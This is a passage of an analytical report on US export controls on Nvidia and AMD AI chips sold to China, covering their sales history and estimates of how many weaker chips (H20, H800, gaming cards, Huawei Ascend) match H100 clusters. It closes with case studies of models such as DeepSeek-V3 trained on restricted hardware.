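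In August, the government granted the first licenses and announced that Nvidia and AMD would give it 15% of the revenue from these sales. The arrangement had a weak legal basis, because the main export-control statute bars fees for license applications. Later that month, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said the government had not published a regulation implementing the requirement, according to Fortune (2025).

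Kress also said that Nvidia might sell as much as $5 billion of H20s in the next quarter if geopolitical problems eased, Fortune (2025) reported. In the end, Nvidia earned only about $60 million under all the H20 licenses, just over 1% of that amount, according to the *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* in its February 2026 annual report.

By then China was the main obstacle. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) recounts that China's internet regulator had described some US graphics processors as a security risk and asked whether they contained back doors. Officials also discouraged companies from buying the H20, and in September 2025 they told large technology firms to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a newer card that Nvidia had designed for China. Kress told investors in November that "sizable purchase orders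 never materialized", and blamed geopolitics and stronger competition in China, according to the Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)* (2025). How much each contributed is hard to tell. Chinese chips had improved, but if they had been good enough for buyers to choose them anyway, officials would have had less need to discourage H20 purchases.

Game Industry Library (2026) reports that Nvidia faced possible penalties in China after antitrust regulators there made preliminary findings against it over the degraded products it offered to comply with US rules.

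### Sales in late 2026

The H20 no longer has much of a market. Nvidia has reported no significant revenue from it since the $60 million. In January 2026, BIS also removed much of the reason to buy one by opening case-by-case review for the H200, which has more than six times the H20's TPP and faster memory.

The H200 ran into the same Chinese resistance. In August 2026, Nvidia reported that Chinese government restrictions had kept it from selling all the chips for which it had licenses, and that it had taken a $0.4 billion charge for excess H200s. Sales then picked up briefly. In the quarter that ended on October 25, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H20 and the H200, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). That was about 2% of its $107.6 billion in data-center revenue. On November 17,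 Kress, by then interim chief executive, announced without giving a reason that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its forecast. Earlier that month, Reuters had reported that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports.

Graphics cards that need no license have done better. The RTX 5090 D V2 was still on sale in mid-2026, and Colorful, a Chinese card maker, denied that China had ever banned it (Mujtaba, 2026, *Colorful Says China Never Actually Banned the RTX 5090 D v2*). Nvidia also sells the RTX Pro 5500, a workstation card that complies with the export rules. Chinese customers reportedly ordered $70 billion worth of Nvidia GPUs, but the company could supply only about 1% of that, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU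 order*. The order figure may be inflated, since it equals about 60% of Nvidia's worldwide revenue in its latest quarter and buyers who expect a shortage often order more than they need. Even so, it suggests that supply limited sales of the RTX Pro 5500 more than US rules or Chinese policy did. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, described compliant cards and chips rented abroad as China's two routes to Nvidia computing power, and found both running short in November.

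Nvidia's accounts give only a rough idea of how large this business is. It reported $7.9 billion in revenue from customers based in China and Hong Kong for the quarter that ended on July 26, 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier. Hopper data-center chips shipped to China accounted for less than $0.9 billion, so about $7 billion or more came from other sales. But Nvidia assigns revenue by the location of the direct customer's headquarters, so the total can include gaming cards that Chinese companies resell around the world and chips they install in other countries.

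Chip counts are scarcer than revenue figures. Chinese AI companies bought a million Nvidia GPUs in one year, and compliant chips helped fill the supply gap, according to a report covered in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia GPUs in a single year*. If that is right, the market for chips below the limits has at times been large enough to justify designing products for it, despite the risk of another $4.5 billion charge.

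### Compliance or circumvention

Nvidia has described its China-specific products as simply complying with the rules. When it confirmed the A800 in November 2022, it said the chip met the government's "clear test for reduced export control" and that nobody could program it to exceed the limits. In February 2024, Huang said Nvidia had "immediately paused" and "reset" its products for China after the second rule. An exporter who stays below a published limit is doing what the rule allows.

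US officials have been less consistent. On December 2, 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told a defense forum in California that if a company redesigned a chip around a particular cut line in a way that enabled China to do AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day." Nine days later, she said that American companies "can, will and should sell AI chips" to China, as long as they withheld the most powerful ones. The two statements are consistent only if the government will accept some level of performance, and chipmakers could reasonably have assumed that the limits she had published in October set that level.

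The case that the A800 and H800 defeated the purpose of the rule is strong, given BIS's own finding about how well some chips under the 2022 limits could train models. The H20 is harder to judge, because the 2023 limits did much of what BIS wanted for training but very little for inference. The usefulness of a chip at the limit matters more than how close a product comes to it. A gap of 1% or 2% shows that Nvidia designed to the limit, but products will bunch just below any limit that companies take seriously, much as firms often stay just under the size at which a labor law begins to apply.

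After the 2023 rule, Nvidia built at least seven more products for China, and AMD made the MI308. The Rhodium Group had thought the rule might discourage such designs altogether. It took the message to chip developers to be "don't even bother", because the rules would catch up with anything they made for China, and it judged that AMD's plans for a Chinese version of its chips were finished. The warning was not very credible, since officials took about 14 months after the H20 began shipping to restrict it, and Nvidia had earned billions of dollars from the chip by then.

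Huang has argued that the larger mistake is to give up the Chinese market. In April 2026, he called conceding it "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). He had a commercial interest in saying so. In 2025 and 2026, China also turned away chips that the United States was willing to sell, which weakens his argument. The argument is stronger for workstation and gaming cards, which Chinese buyers evidently still want.

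Regulators could rely less on sharp limits and more on judgments about individual products, as they did with the H20 in April 2025. Manufacturers would find it harder to design to a limit because they would no longer know exactly where it is. But a company could also follow the published rule, as Nvidia did, and still be left with billions of dollars' worth of chips it can't sell. A cautious manufacturer might respond by showing its designs to BIS before production or by leaving a wider margin below the limits. It might also decide that lobbying the White House is more effective, a view that the July 2025 reversal of the H20 decision would support.

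## Estimating what a cluster of weaker chips can do

Officials deciding whether to allow a chip need to know what a buyer could do with thousands of them. A first estimate takes one line of arithmetic:

useful training power = number of chips × peak speed per chip × share of peak achieved

The first figure comes from an order form and the second from a data sheet. The third is harder to estimate because it depends on the model, the software and the network as well as the chip.

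### From peak speed to useful speed

Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) is the share of its hardware's peak speed that a cluster achieves. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers that can have fractional parts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual formula, which multiplies the tokens a cluster processes per second by the operations each token requires, then divides by the hardware's peak speed. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token. Two of them, a multiplication and an addition, run the token through the model, and about four calculate how to correct the weight.

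Training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10^24 operations. A thousand H100s, each with a peak of 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, would finish in 184 days if they achieved 40% of that peak.

The guide advises developers to aim for more than 40%, but many get much less. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) puts one training run on Nvidia's B300, a far newer chip than the H100, at 21% of peak while running steadily and 18% with slow restarts included. *Mecellem Models* (2026) reports 19% to 21% for small Turkish legal models trained on H100s. Software alone can change the result a lot. On a cluster of Huawei chips, *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) reports an increase from 11.67% with a public recipe to 34.22% after reorganizing the work and rewriting key routines. An analyst who knows exactly how many chips a company owns could still misjudge its training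 power by a factor of two or three.

More detailed information about a cluster allows better estimates. The performance model in *MoFa* (2025) predicted the training speed of a 70-billion-parameter model to within 0.4% on 128 GPUs and 2.4% on 1,024. But its inputs include how the operator divides the work and handles breakdowns, which a regulator would rarely know.

### How developers divide the work

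In data parallelism, each group of chips has its own copy of the model and works on different examples. After every step, the groups average their corrections so that the copies stay identical. They exchange a lot of data, but much of this can happen while the chips are still calculating. The main constraint is batch size, the number of examples the model processes between corrections. Beyond some size, extra examples improve the model less, so a developer can't add groups indefinitely.

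Tensor parallelism splits the multiplications within each layer of the model across several chips. Each chip computes a partial result, and the chips must combine these results several times per layer before continuing. This requires very fast links, so developers usually keep tensor parallelism inside one server.

Pipeline parallelism splits a model's layers into successive stages, each on a different chip. Each chip passes results only to its neighbor, so a slower link can handle the traffic, but the last chips are idle when a batch starts and the first ones run out of work before it ends. With p stages and a batch cut into m pieces, the idle share is (p − 1)/(m + p − 1). With four stages and 12 pieces, the chips are idle for 3/15 of the time, or 20%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives a range of 15% to 25% for four stages.

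Large training runs combine these methods to suit the network. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes training on Huawei systems in which links between large groups of chips are about ten times slower than links within a group. To keep the heaviest traffic on the fast links, the team gave each group a full copy of the model's weights, split among its chips. When they trained a 505-billion-weight model on 384 cards, exchanging weights and corrections took only 2.9% of the time for each step.

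Chips with little memory make this harder, because a model must be split across more of them. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, because the chips store the weight, its correction and several running averages. The 70-billion-weight model therefore needs 1,120 gigabytes, or at least 14 H100s, 12 H20s or 47 RTX 4090s, before counting intermediate results. In the *SLAI T-Rex* project, each processor had 64 gigabytes, so the engineers initially had to split tensors across four processors. Communication took 52% of the measured processing time before they reduced the split for part of the model and moved some data to the host computers.

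The effect of a slow link depends on how fast the chip calculates. Suppose the 70-billion-weight model has 80 layers, each 8,192 numbers wide, and eight chips share every layer. For each token and layer, a chip does about 656 million operations and sends about 115 kilobytes. The table shows how long each takes at peak speed. Advertised link speeds count both directions, so a chip can send at only half the advertised speed.

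| Chip and link speed | Arithmetic (millionths of a second) | Exchange (millionths of a second) | Exchange relative to arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 900 GB/s | 0.66 | 0.25 | 38% |
| H800, 400 GB/s | 0.66 | 0.57 | 86% |
| H20, 900 GB/s | 4.43 | 0.25 | 6% |
| RTX 4090, 64 GB/s | 1.99 | 3.58 | 180% |

Engineers can work around much of the H800's apparently severe disadvantage here by having four chips share each layer instead of eight. The exchange then falls to 37% of the arithmetic, about the same as for the H100, but each chip has to hold twice as much of the model. The H20 calculates so slowly that its link hardly constrains it, and it may well achieve a higher share of its peak than the H100 does.

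Faster chips benefit more from fast links. *Performance Modeling and Workload Analysis of Distributed Large Language Model Training* (2024) projected that connecting H100 servers through Nvidia's high-speed switches, instead of an ordinary data-center network, would roughly double their speed in training a model the size of GPT-3.

### Replacing 1,000 H100s with H20s

Tom's Hardware's *The tale of Nvidia's HGX H20* gives the H20 a peak of 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second. The H100's peak is 989 trillion, so matching 1,000 H100s on arithmetic alone takes 1,000 × 989/148, or 6,683 H20s. Rounding up to full eight-chip servers makes it 6,688.

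The rest of the comparison depends on these assumptions:

- Both clusters achieve the same share of peak.
- An H20 uses 400 watts and costs $13,000, the middle of the range in Tom's Hardware. An H100 uses 700 watts and costs $27,500, the middle of the range in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026).
- An H20 server draws 4.2 kilowatts and costs $150,000, according to figures the Institute for Progress (IFP) collected. An H100 server draws 10.2 kilowatts, like the H200 server in the same source, and costs ten times as much as one chip.
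- Every chip has its own network port, the switches have 64 ports each, and the network has enough capacity for all the chips to communicate at full speed.

| | 1,000 H100s | 6,688 H20s | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | 125 | 836 | 6.7 |
| Power, chips only | 0.7 MW | 2.7 MW | 3.8 |
| Power, whole servers | 1.3 MW | 3.5 MW | 2.8 |
| Network switches | About 48 | About 520 | 11 |
| Price, chips only | $27.5 million | $87 million | 3.2 |
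| Price, whole servers | $34 million | $125 million | 3.6 |
| Total memory | 80 TB | 642 TB | 8.0 |

The number of switches grows faster than the number of chips because two layers of 64-port switches can connect at most 2,048 chips at full speed, and the H20 cluster is large enough to need a third layer. A builder could save money by giving each server fewer ports, but the chips would then take longer to exchange corrections.

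The server power figures are uncertain. The 4.2 kilowatts given for an H20 server leaves only 1 kilowatt for everything besides the chips, while the H100 figure leaves 4.6. The H20 figure may be typical use and the H100 figure a maximum. If the rest of each H20 server also drew 4.6 kilowatts, the H20 cluster would use 6.5 megawatts, about five times as much as the H100s. At an assumed 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, the extra electricity would cost less than $4 million a year. Finding a site with enough power is likely to be harder than paying for it.

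The assumption that both chips achieve the same share of their peak performance could be wrong in either direction. If the H100s achieve 40% and the H20s 50%, 5,346 H20s are enough. If the H20s achieve only 30%, the buyer needs 8,910. The H20s' share could be lower because a batch may not divide evenly among the servers. If a batch contains 1,024 examples and each server takes whole examples, 188 of the 836 H20 servers get two examples, and the other 648 get one and then wait, which wastes 39% of the cluster's capacity. The 125 H100 servers get eight or nine examples each and lose about 9%. Engineers can reduce the waste by letting several servers work on one example, but this increases communication.

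A government or a large technology company can afford an extra $90 million. The number of chips is a bigger obstacle at the scale of the largest training clusters. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) estimates that about 1.46 million H20s would have been installed by the end of 2025. Together, they equal about 218,000 H100s in arithmetic performance. One US company, xAI, already had 200,000 H100s and H200s in its "Colossus" fleet in June 2025, plus 30,000 newer chips. The 2023 limits therefore restricted training much more than the number of H20s sold might suggest.

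### The same chips for inference

Generating text for a few users depends mainly on memory bandwidth. An H20 has 4,000 gigabytes a second and an H100 has 3,350, so about 838 H20s match 1,000 H100s. The H20s cost around $11 million, compared with $27.5 million for the H100s, and the chips use less than half the power. By the measure that matters most in training, it would take about 6,700 H20s to match the same 1,000 H100s.

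Patel, Nishball and Xie reported the H20's advantage in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (2023), about three weeks after the October 2023 rule. The H100 is still much faster at reading prompts, so a company with both could use H100s to read prompts and H20s to write the answers.

### The B30A and H200 estimates

The H20 lost most of its arithmetic performance, but a chip with half the performance of the best one, at about half the price, would offer about the same performance per dollar. In 2025, Nvidia was reportedly planning such a chip for China, the B30A, with one processor die and four memory stacks, half as many of each as the B300.

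IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) estimated that a cluster of B30As would cost about 20% more than a B300 cluster with the same peak arithmetic and memory bandwidth. Its calculation starts from the cost of a typical cluster used to train leading models, spread over the hardware's working life: 71% for servers, 19% for the network between them and 10% for energy. It then estimates how each part would change:

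- Servers would cost 1.1 times as much. IFP put an eight-chip B30A server at $293,000 and a B300 server at $530,000, and the buyer needs two of the first for each of the second.
- The network would cost twice as much, since it has to connect twice as many chips.
- Energy would cost 0.8 times as much, because IFP assumed that a B300 server draws 2.4 times the power of a B30A server.

The total is 0.71 × 1.1 + 0.19 × 2 + 0.10 × 0.8, or 1.24. IFP also assumed that both clusters would achieve the same share of their peak performance, which is reasonable for two chips with the same ratio of arithmetic speed to memory speed.

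Several of these inputs are guesses about a chip that nobody could buy. IFP took the server prices and the power ratio from comparisons between the H20 and the H200. The power ratio is doubtful, since a server with half the silicon should still need about as much power for its other parts. This hardly affects the premium, because energy is a small share of the cost. The server price matters more, and if a B30A server cost 65% as much as a B300 server instead of 55%, the premium would rise from 24% to about 38%. IFP opposed the sale, and a low premium helped its case, but a buyer would probably accept 38% too. In November 2025, the Trump administration decided against selling China Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B30A.

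For the H200, which the administration did approve, IFP estimated a premium of about 50% for training. It used cloud rental prices rather than server prices and compared the chips on 8-bit arithmetic. The table applies IFP's method to the server figures IFP published, with the cost of a B300 cluster set to 1.00. The H20 row uses purchase prices because IFP gives no rental price for it. The A100 and V100 rows use 16-bit speeds because neither chip supports the 8-bit format.

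| Chip | Servers per B300 server | Server cost | Network cost | Energy cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| B30A | 2 | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 1.24 |
| H200 | 2.25 | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 1.45 |
| A100 | 7.2 | 1.36 | 1.37 | 0.31 | 3.04 |
| H20 | 15.2 | 3.05 | 2.89 | 0.42 | 6.37 |
| V100 | 36 | 2.33 | 6.84 | 0.83 | 10.00 |

The H200 would fare worse if developers trained models in 4-bit arithmetic, which the B300 supports and the H200 does not. With the B300's 4-bit speed, the same calculation gives a premium of more than 300%. IFP knew of no leading developer using this speed in training at the end of 2025.

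IFP estimated that inference on the H200 would cost between the same and five times as much as on newer chips, depending on the job. Nvidia had advertised its newer GB200 system as 30 times faster per chip than older chips. IFP divided that by 2 because Nvidia's comparison used 4-bit arithmetic for only one side, by 3.5 because the comparison assumed poor links between the older chips, and by 2.5 because the older chips were cheaper. This leaves the GB200 with about 1.7 times the performance per dollar. The second adjustment favors the H200 because it assumes a large, fast network that Nvidia no longer appeared to sell for that chip.

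Later benchmarks suggest that parity was too optimistic for large models. In SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar*, which uses ownership costs from July 2026, a million tokens at a moderate response speed cost $0.10 on the B300 and $0.44 on the H100. At a faster speed, they cost $0.16 on the B300 and $1.16 on the H100. SemiAnalysis' *Qwen 3.5 397B-A17B · Performance per Dollar* puts the H200's cost per token at about half the H100's on another model. Together, the two benchmarks imply that the H200 costs roughly two to four times as much per token as the B300, which is within IFP's range but well above its low end.

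### Why a large deficit is harder to make up

When the performance gap between chips is small, most of the extra spending goes to more of the same equipment. A buyer with H200s needs slightly more than twice as many servers as one with B300s, but each server is cheaper, so the total server cost rises by less than a quarter. A buyer with V100s needs 36 times as many servers, and the network alone costs almost seven times as much as the entire B300 cluster. That network estimate is probably too low because it leaves out the extra layers of switches.

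Distance between chips also slows a cluster. A bigger cluster fills more racks, so more of its traffic passes through several switches. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* says that scattering a job at random across a 512-GPU cluster can make the job two to three times slower.

Breakdowns also become more frequent. Suppose each chip interrupts the run once in 50,000 hours on average, and each interruption lasts half an hour. A cluster of 1,000 H100s stops every 50 hours and loses 1% of its time. The equivalent 6,688 H20s stop every 7.5 hours and lose about 7%. With ten times as many chips, the H100s lose 10% and the H20s about two-thirds, unless engineers shorten the restarts or keep the run going around failed chips. Large developers do both, but each takes skill, spare hardware and time.

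### Huawei's CloudMatrix 384

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 is the best-documented attempt to make up for weaker chips by using more of them. It connects 384 Huawei-designed Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks, four of which hold only network switches. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that bandwidth between servers is less than 3% lower than bandwidth within one. Tensor parallelism can therefore extend well beyond a single server.

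*Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) compares the system with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which links 72 chips in one rack. Each Ascend chip has about a third of the performance of one of Nvidia's, but Huawei's system uses more than five times as many. The power figures in the table are from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*.

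| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 |
| Peak 16-bit speed | 300 petaflops | About 180 petaflops |
| Power | 559 kW | 145 kW |
| Peak speed per kilowatt | 0.54 petaflops | 1.24 petaflops |

CloudMatrix also has 3.6 times the memory and 2.1 times the memory bandwidth. Much of the extra cost and power comes from the network, which uses 6,912 optical transceivers, or 18 per chip. Nvidia announced a similar design for 256 H100s in 2022 but never put it into production, because the optical parts made it too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable, according to Patel and colleagues.

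Those are peak speeds. Zuo and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1, a large Chinese model, on 256 of the chips and measured 5,655 tokens a second per chip for reading prompts and 1,943 for writing answers. Both speeds are about 90% of the published H100 results they cite. The comparison is rough because most of the researchers worked for Huawei and the H100 tests handled more simultaneous requests. They did not test the GB200 rack.

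For training, the 34.22% utilization reported in *SLAI T-Rex* is the more useful figure. At that rate, a full CloudMatrix would sustain about 103 petaflops, roughly the same as 260 H100s running at 40% of peak. With the untuned recipe, it would match fewer than 90 of those H100s.

Patel and colleagues argued that the system's power consumption hardly matters in China, which has been adding generating capacity quickly. Chip supply is a more serious limit. IFP objected that comparing whole systems is misleading because anyone can network more servers together, and that price and production volume matter more. This objection seems right, because a design that needs about three chips to do the work of one of Nvidia's poorly suits a country that can't make enough chips.

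CloudMatrix is also weak evidence of what chips below the US limits can do, because its Ascend 910C chips are far above the main US threshold. Each performs 780 trillion 16-bit operations a second, more than five times as many as the H20. Reaching 300 petaflops would take about 2,027 H20s.

### Game consoles and gaming cards

Improvised clusters show what happens when the chips are cheap and the links are poor. In 2010, the US Air Force Research Laboratory unveiled the Condor Cluster, built from about 1,760 PlayStation 3 consoles together with some GPUs and ordinary servers. It cost about $2 million, a small fraction of the price of a conventional supercomputer with the same peak of about 500 trillion operations a second. (A single H100 now has about twice that peak, although in less precise arithmetic.)

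The Air Force used Condor for work such as processing radar images and recognizing patterns. These tasks can tolerate slow connections because each console can work on its own piece of an image and send back a small result. Training a large language model on Condor would have been impractical. Each console had 256 megabytes of main memory, so storing the 70-billion-weight model during training would take more than 4,000 of them. Their network connections were also about 3,600 times slower than the H100's main link. Broken consoles had also become harder to replace, because Sony had removed the option of running other operating systems earlier that year.

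Gaming cards are a more current concern. Workshops in China have rebuilt cards such as the RTX 4090 to fit into servers, sometimes with more memory. Counting only arithmetic speed, about 3,000 RTX 4090s match 1,000 H100s. At the launch price of $1,599 each, they would cost $4.8 million, less than a fifth as much as the H100s. Nvidia halves the card's speed for the kind of 16-bit arithmetic that training normally uses, so a match would take about 6,000 cards. Even those would cost about $9.6 million, less than two-fifths as much as the H100s.

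The savings disappear in a large training run. When eight cards share each layer of the 70-billion-weight model, they spend almost twice as long exchanging results as calculating, even with a direct connection at full speed. In practice, the data usually has to pass through the host computer's memory. Pipeline parallelism sends less data between cards, but each card has only 24 gigabytes of memory, so the model has to be divided into many stages, which increases idle time.

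The cards do much better on jobs that don't require constant communication between them. A model with 30 billion weights, stored at 4 bits each, takes up 15 gigabytes and fits on one RTX 4090. The card can read through the whole model about 67 times a second. A thousand cards can run a thousand copies for different users with almost no traffic between them. The cards are also useful for adapting small models to new tasks and running many small experiments at once.

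## Checking the estimate against models trained on weaker chips

Going by peak speeds, a developer needs almost seven H20s to replace one H100 in training, while an H800 should do nearly as well as an H100 if engineers can work around its slower links. Chinese companies have reported training large models on both chips. The evidence is much better for the H800, because the company that used it explained in detail how it did so.

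### Tencent's Hunyuan-Large

In November 2024, the Chinese technology company Tencent released Hunyuan-Large, a language model that has 389 billion weights and uses 52 billion of them for each token. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) argued the same month that Tencent had trained the model on H20s, which Nvidia could then sell in China without a license.

They report that Tencent named the H20 as the training chip in the README file it published with the code, and this is their main evidence. (Tencent names no training chip in its *Hunyuan Large* model card on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.) They then asked what they could have learned from the code alone, and eliminated one group of chips at a time.

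| Feature of the training code | Chips the researchers ruled out |
|---|---|
| Uses NCCL, Nvidia's software for communication between chips | AMD chips |
| Calculates in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format | Nvidia chips older than the A100's generation, such as the V100 |
| Turns on GPUDirect RDMA, which lets chips in different servers exchange data without going through the main processor | Gaming cards such as the RTX 4090 |

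The script is also configured for eight chips per server and several bonded network connections, which suggests a data center. Its detailed network settings suggest that Tencent used its own machines, since cloud providers rarely let customers adjust such settings.

That leaves Nvidia's data-center chips from the A100 onward. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they could not narrow the list further from the code, which can't be used to distinguish a legal H20 from a restricted A100 or H100. Tencent had reported using restricted A100s for an image model that May, so the case for the H20 rests on the README, and a company that had used smuggled chips would have had good reason to name a legal one.

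Even the elimination is less certain than it looks. AMD's equivalent of NCCL accepts the same settings, so that developers can run code written for Nvidia chips with few changes. The scripts that developers publish to help outsiders adapt a finished model may also differ from the ones they used to train it.

Tencent's account is plausible, though. Tencent trained Hunyuan-Large on about 7 trillion tokens, which took roughly 2.2 × 10^24 operations. At 40% of peak throughput, that is about 10 million H20-hours, or 85 days on 5,000 chips. A company of Tencent's size could have bought that many.

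The model was good but not at the frontier. According to Tencent, the version before chat training scored 88.4% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 85.2% for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released in July. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the chat version scored 42.4% and Llama scored 51.1%. Tencent compared its model only with others that anyone can download. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which can't be downloaded, had scored about 59% on GPQA Diamond in June.

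### How much slower the H20 is

Gupta and colleagues put the H20 at three-quarters of the H100's performance. Their source is a hardware-news article whose headline lists 41% fewer cores and 28% lower performance for the H20. The specification sheets don't support the three-quarters estimate for training, because nothing on them is near 75% of the H100's level. The H20 has only 15% of the H100's peak arithmetic speed, while its memory and main link are as good or better.

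The mistake changes what we can conclude from the case. If an H20 ran at three-quarters of the speed of an H100, 1,333 H20s would match 1,000 H100s, and careful programming might cover most of the difference. At 15% of the speed, the buyer needs about 6,700 H20s. If Tencent did train Hunyuan-Large on H20s, it mostly made up for the weaker chips by paying for more of them or running them for longer.

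Gupta and colleagues credit Tencent's success to techniques such as splitting the model across chips and calculating in 16 bits. These techniques help developers use the speed a chip has, but they can't restore the 85% that Nvidia removed. Their point about the H20's larger memory is stronger, because that memory does reduce communication between chips.

### DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. It trained the model on 2,048 H800s in 2.788 million chip-hours, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026). That is 57 days if every chip ran the whole time. DeepSeek put the cost at $5.576 million, assuming an H800 rents for $2 an hour.

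The $5.576 million excludes earlier research and trial runs, but many people took it for the full cost of developing the model. DeepSeek had said so in writing, as Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* pointed out that the company listed these exclusions, and heise's *DeepSeek* says the sum is probably a small part of the total. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by the company's engineers, describes some of the excluded work. Before the final run, they tested 8-bit training on models with 16 billion and 230 billion weights. The figure also leaves out salaries and is based on the price of renting chips. Buying 2,048 chips at $27,500 each, the price assumed earlier for an H100, would cost about $56 million.

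The figure is believable as the cost of the final run alone. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used standard formulas to predict 2.5 million chip-hours for a model of this size, close to what DeepSeek reported. It concluded that the design follows the known relation between model size, data and computing power.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or worse and took 30.84 million GPU-hours to train on H100s. V3 needed an eleventh of that time on a weaker chip, which seems to show that software mattered more than hardware. The table breaks down the difference using the operations per token that Zhao and colleagues give for both models.

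| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | H800 | H100 |
| Weights used per token | 37 billion of 671 billion | All 405 billion |
| Operations per token | 250 billion | 2,448 billion |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 15.6 trillion |
| Total operations | 3.7 × 10^24 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Chip-hours | 2.788 million | 30.84 million |
| Useful operations per chip per second | About 370 trillion | About 340 trillion |

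Nearly all of the saving comes from the design of DeepSeek's model, which does about a tenth as much arithmetic per token as Meta's. Meta could have built such a model too. Each H800 did about as much useful work per hour as each of Meta's H100s. This comparison somewhat favors the H800, because DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8 bits, at which the chip is twice as fast as at the 16 bits Meta used. Even so, the result fits the estimate that a slower link alone is only a small handicap for a skilled developer, and it supports BIS's conclusion about chips that met the 2022 limits.

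It is not a test of the 2023 limits, which restricted the H800 more than a year before V3 came out.

In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 performed about as well as the leading closed models of the time, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o from May 2024. OpenAI had already released o1, which reasons at length before answering. DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model built on V3, roughly matched o1 in January 2025, four months after OpenAI previewed o1.

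### Designing a model for slow links

The link between H800s in the same server can send 200 gigabytes a second in each direction, of which DeepSeek achieved about 160. The network between servers provides 50 gigabytes a second per chip, of which DeepSeek achieved about 40. Zhao and colleagues describe how these two speeds shaped the model as well as the software.

DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism during training because it needs fast links between chips, which Nvidia had slowed. Instead, it relied on a mixture-of-experts design. Most of V3's layers contain 256 small networks, called experts, and each token goes to the eight that suit it best, plus one that every token uses. Since the experts sit on different chips, the chips have to send tokens back and forth constantly.

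When a layer's experts are spread over eight servers, a token might have to cross the slow network eight times. DeepSeek placed 32 experts on each server and restricted every token to experts on at most four servers. A chip sends the token once to each of those servers, so the slow network carries at most four copies instead of eight, and the faster link inside each server takes the token to the right experts. DeepSeek also sent tokens to the experts as 8-bit numbers, which halved that traffic, but used 16 bits for the results coming back to preserve accuracy. The chips sent data for one batch while calculating another.

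During training, the workaround used up to 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for communication instead of the model's arithmetic. An H100 cluster would also need to use some for communication, since it has the same network between servers. The workaround is also difficult to engineer. Interconnects estimated that only three to five other laboratories in the world had done many of these optimizations well, so a buyer with H800s and an average team would probably get less out of the chips than DeepSeek did.

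### Later runs and a reported failure

Companies kept using H800s after V3. Baidu trained ERNIE 4.5, which has 300 billion weights, on 2,016 of them. To train its M1 model, the Shanghai company MiniMax used 512 H800s for three weeks of reinforcement learning, in which software rewards the model for good answers. That took about 258,000 chip-hours, at a stated cost of $530,000. Both models came out in mid-2025. They performed roughly as well as what DeepSeek had released about half a year earlier, and worse than the best American models.

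Training on Huawei's chips has gone less smoothly. After R1, Chinese authorities encouraged DeepSeek to switch to Huawei's Ascend processors. DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run for its next model, R2, even with Huawei engineers on site, according to a Financial Times report summarized in The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference, according to insideHPC's summary of the same report, *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025). Gupta told the Financial Times that Huawei's software was thought to be inferior to Nvidia's (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

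Huawei's own engineers, who knew the hardware better than any customer could, had more success. In 2025, they reported training Pangu Ultra MoE, a model with 718 billion weights, on about 6,000 Ascend chips running at 30% of their peak speed.

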